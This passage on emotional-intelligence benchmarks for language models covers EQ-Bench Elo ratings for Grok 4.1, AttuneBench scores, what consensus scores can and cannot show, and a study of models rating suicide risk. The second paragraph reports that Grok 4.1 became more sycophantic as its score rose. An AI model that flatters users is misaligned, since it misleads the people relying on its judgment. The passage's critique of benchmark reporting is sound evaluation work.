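Developers seem to make little use of public EI benchmarks. The EQ-Bench page on LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists only two models, both versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, with ratings of 1586 and 1585. The two are effectively tied, since a one-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning 50.1% of comparisons, and a sample result in EQ-Bench's documentation has a margin of error of about 35 points.

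The ranking also omits the scores EQ-Bench already shows for warmth, compliance, moralising and willingness to push back, none of which count towards the Elo rating. Those are the scores a buyer would most want to see for a model like Grok 4.1, which became more sycophantic as its EI score rose. A useful announcement would give them beside the Elo rating, name the judge model, and include the margin of error.

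Most of the detailed results from 2026 come from outside the large developers, but a single score can still be misleading. AttuneBench's overall scores range only from 50.1 to 54.3, and Opus 4.7, the best model at picking the preferred reply, was the worst at predicting which features of a reply people said they wanted. The AttuneBench leaderboard advises readers to compare all the measures.

### What a consensus score can be used for

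A high consensus score is good evidence that a model knows common norms and usual reactions. A company could use the score to choose an assistant that warns people when most colleagues would find an email rude, provided the norm group resembles those colleagues. A writer could use a high-scoring model to check how most readers will take a joke. In both cases, the user wants to know how most people will react.

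A low score is informative for other jobs too, because a model that doesn't know how people usually react to bad news shouldn't be delivering it. A high score isn't enough to qualify a model to deliver bad news, let alone to provide counselling. *AttuneBench*, which uses people's own reports, also warns against using its scores to approve models for clinical work and asks for a separate safety review.

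That review would need different measures. Lv and colleagues asked models to place people on a five-level scale of suicide risk. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts 72% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese. Most models tended to overestimate the risk when the signs were mixed, as with a user who was frustrated at work but looking forward to a holiday. The scoring gives no credit for a wrong level, whether it is too high or too low. A clinic would need to count overestimates, which lead to unnecessary calls, separately from underestimates, which lead to missed emergencies.
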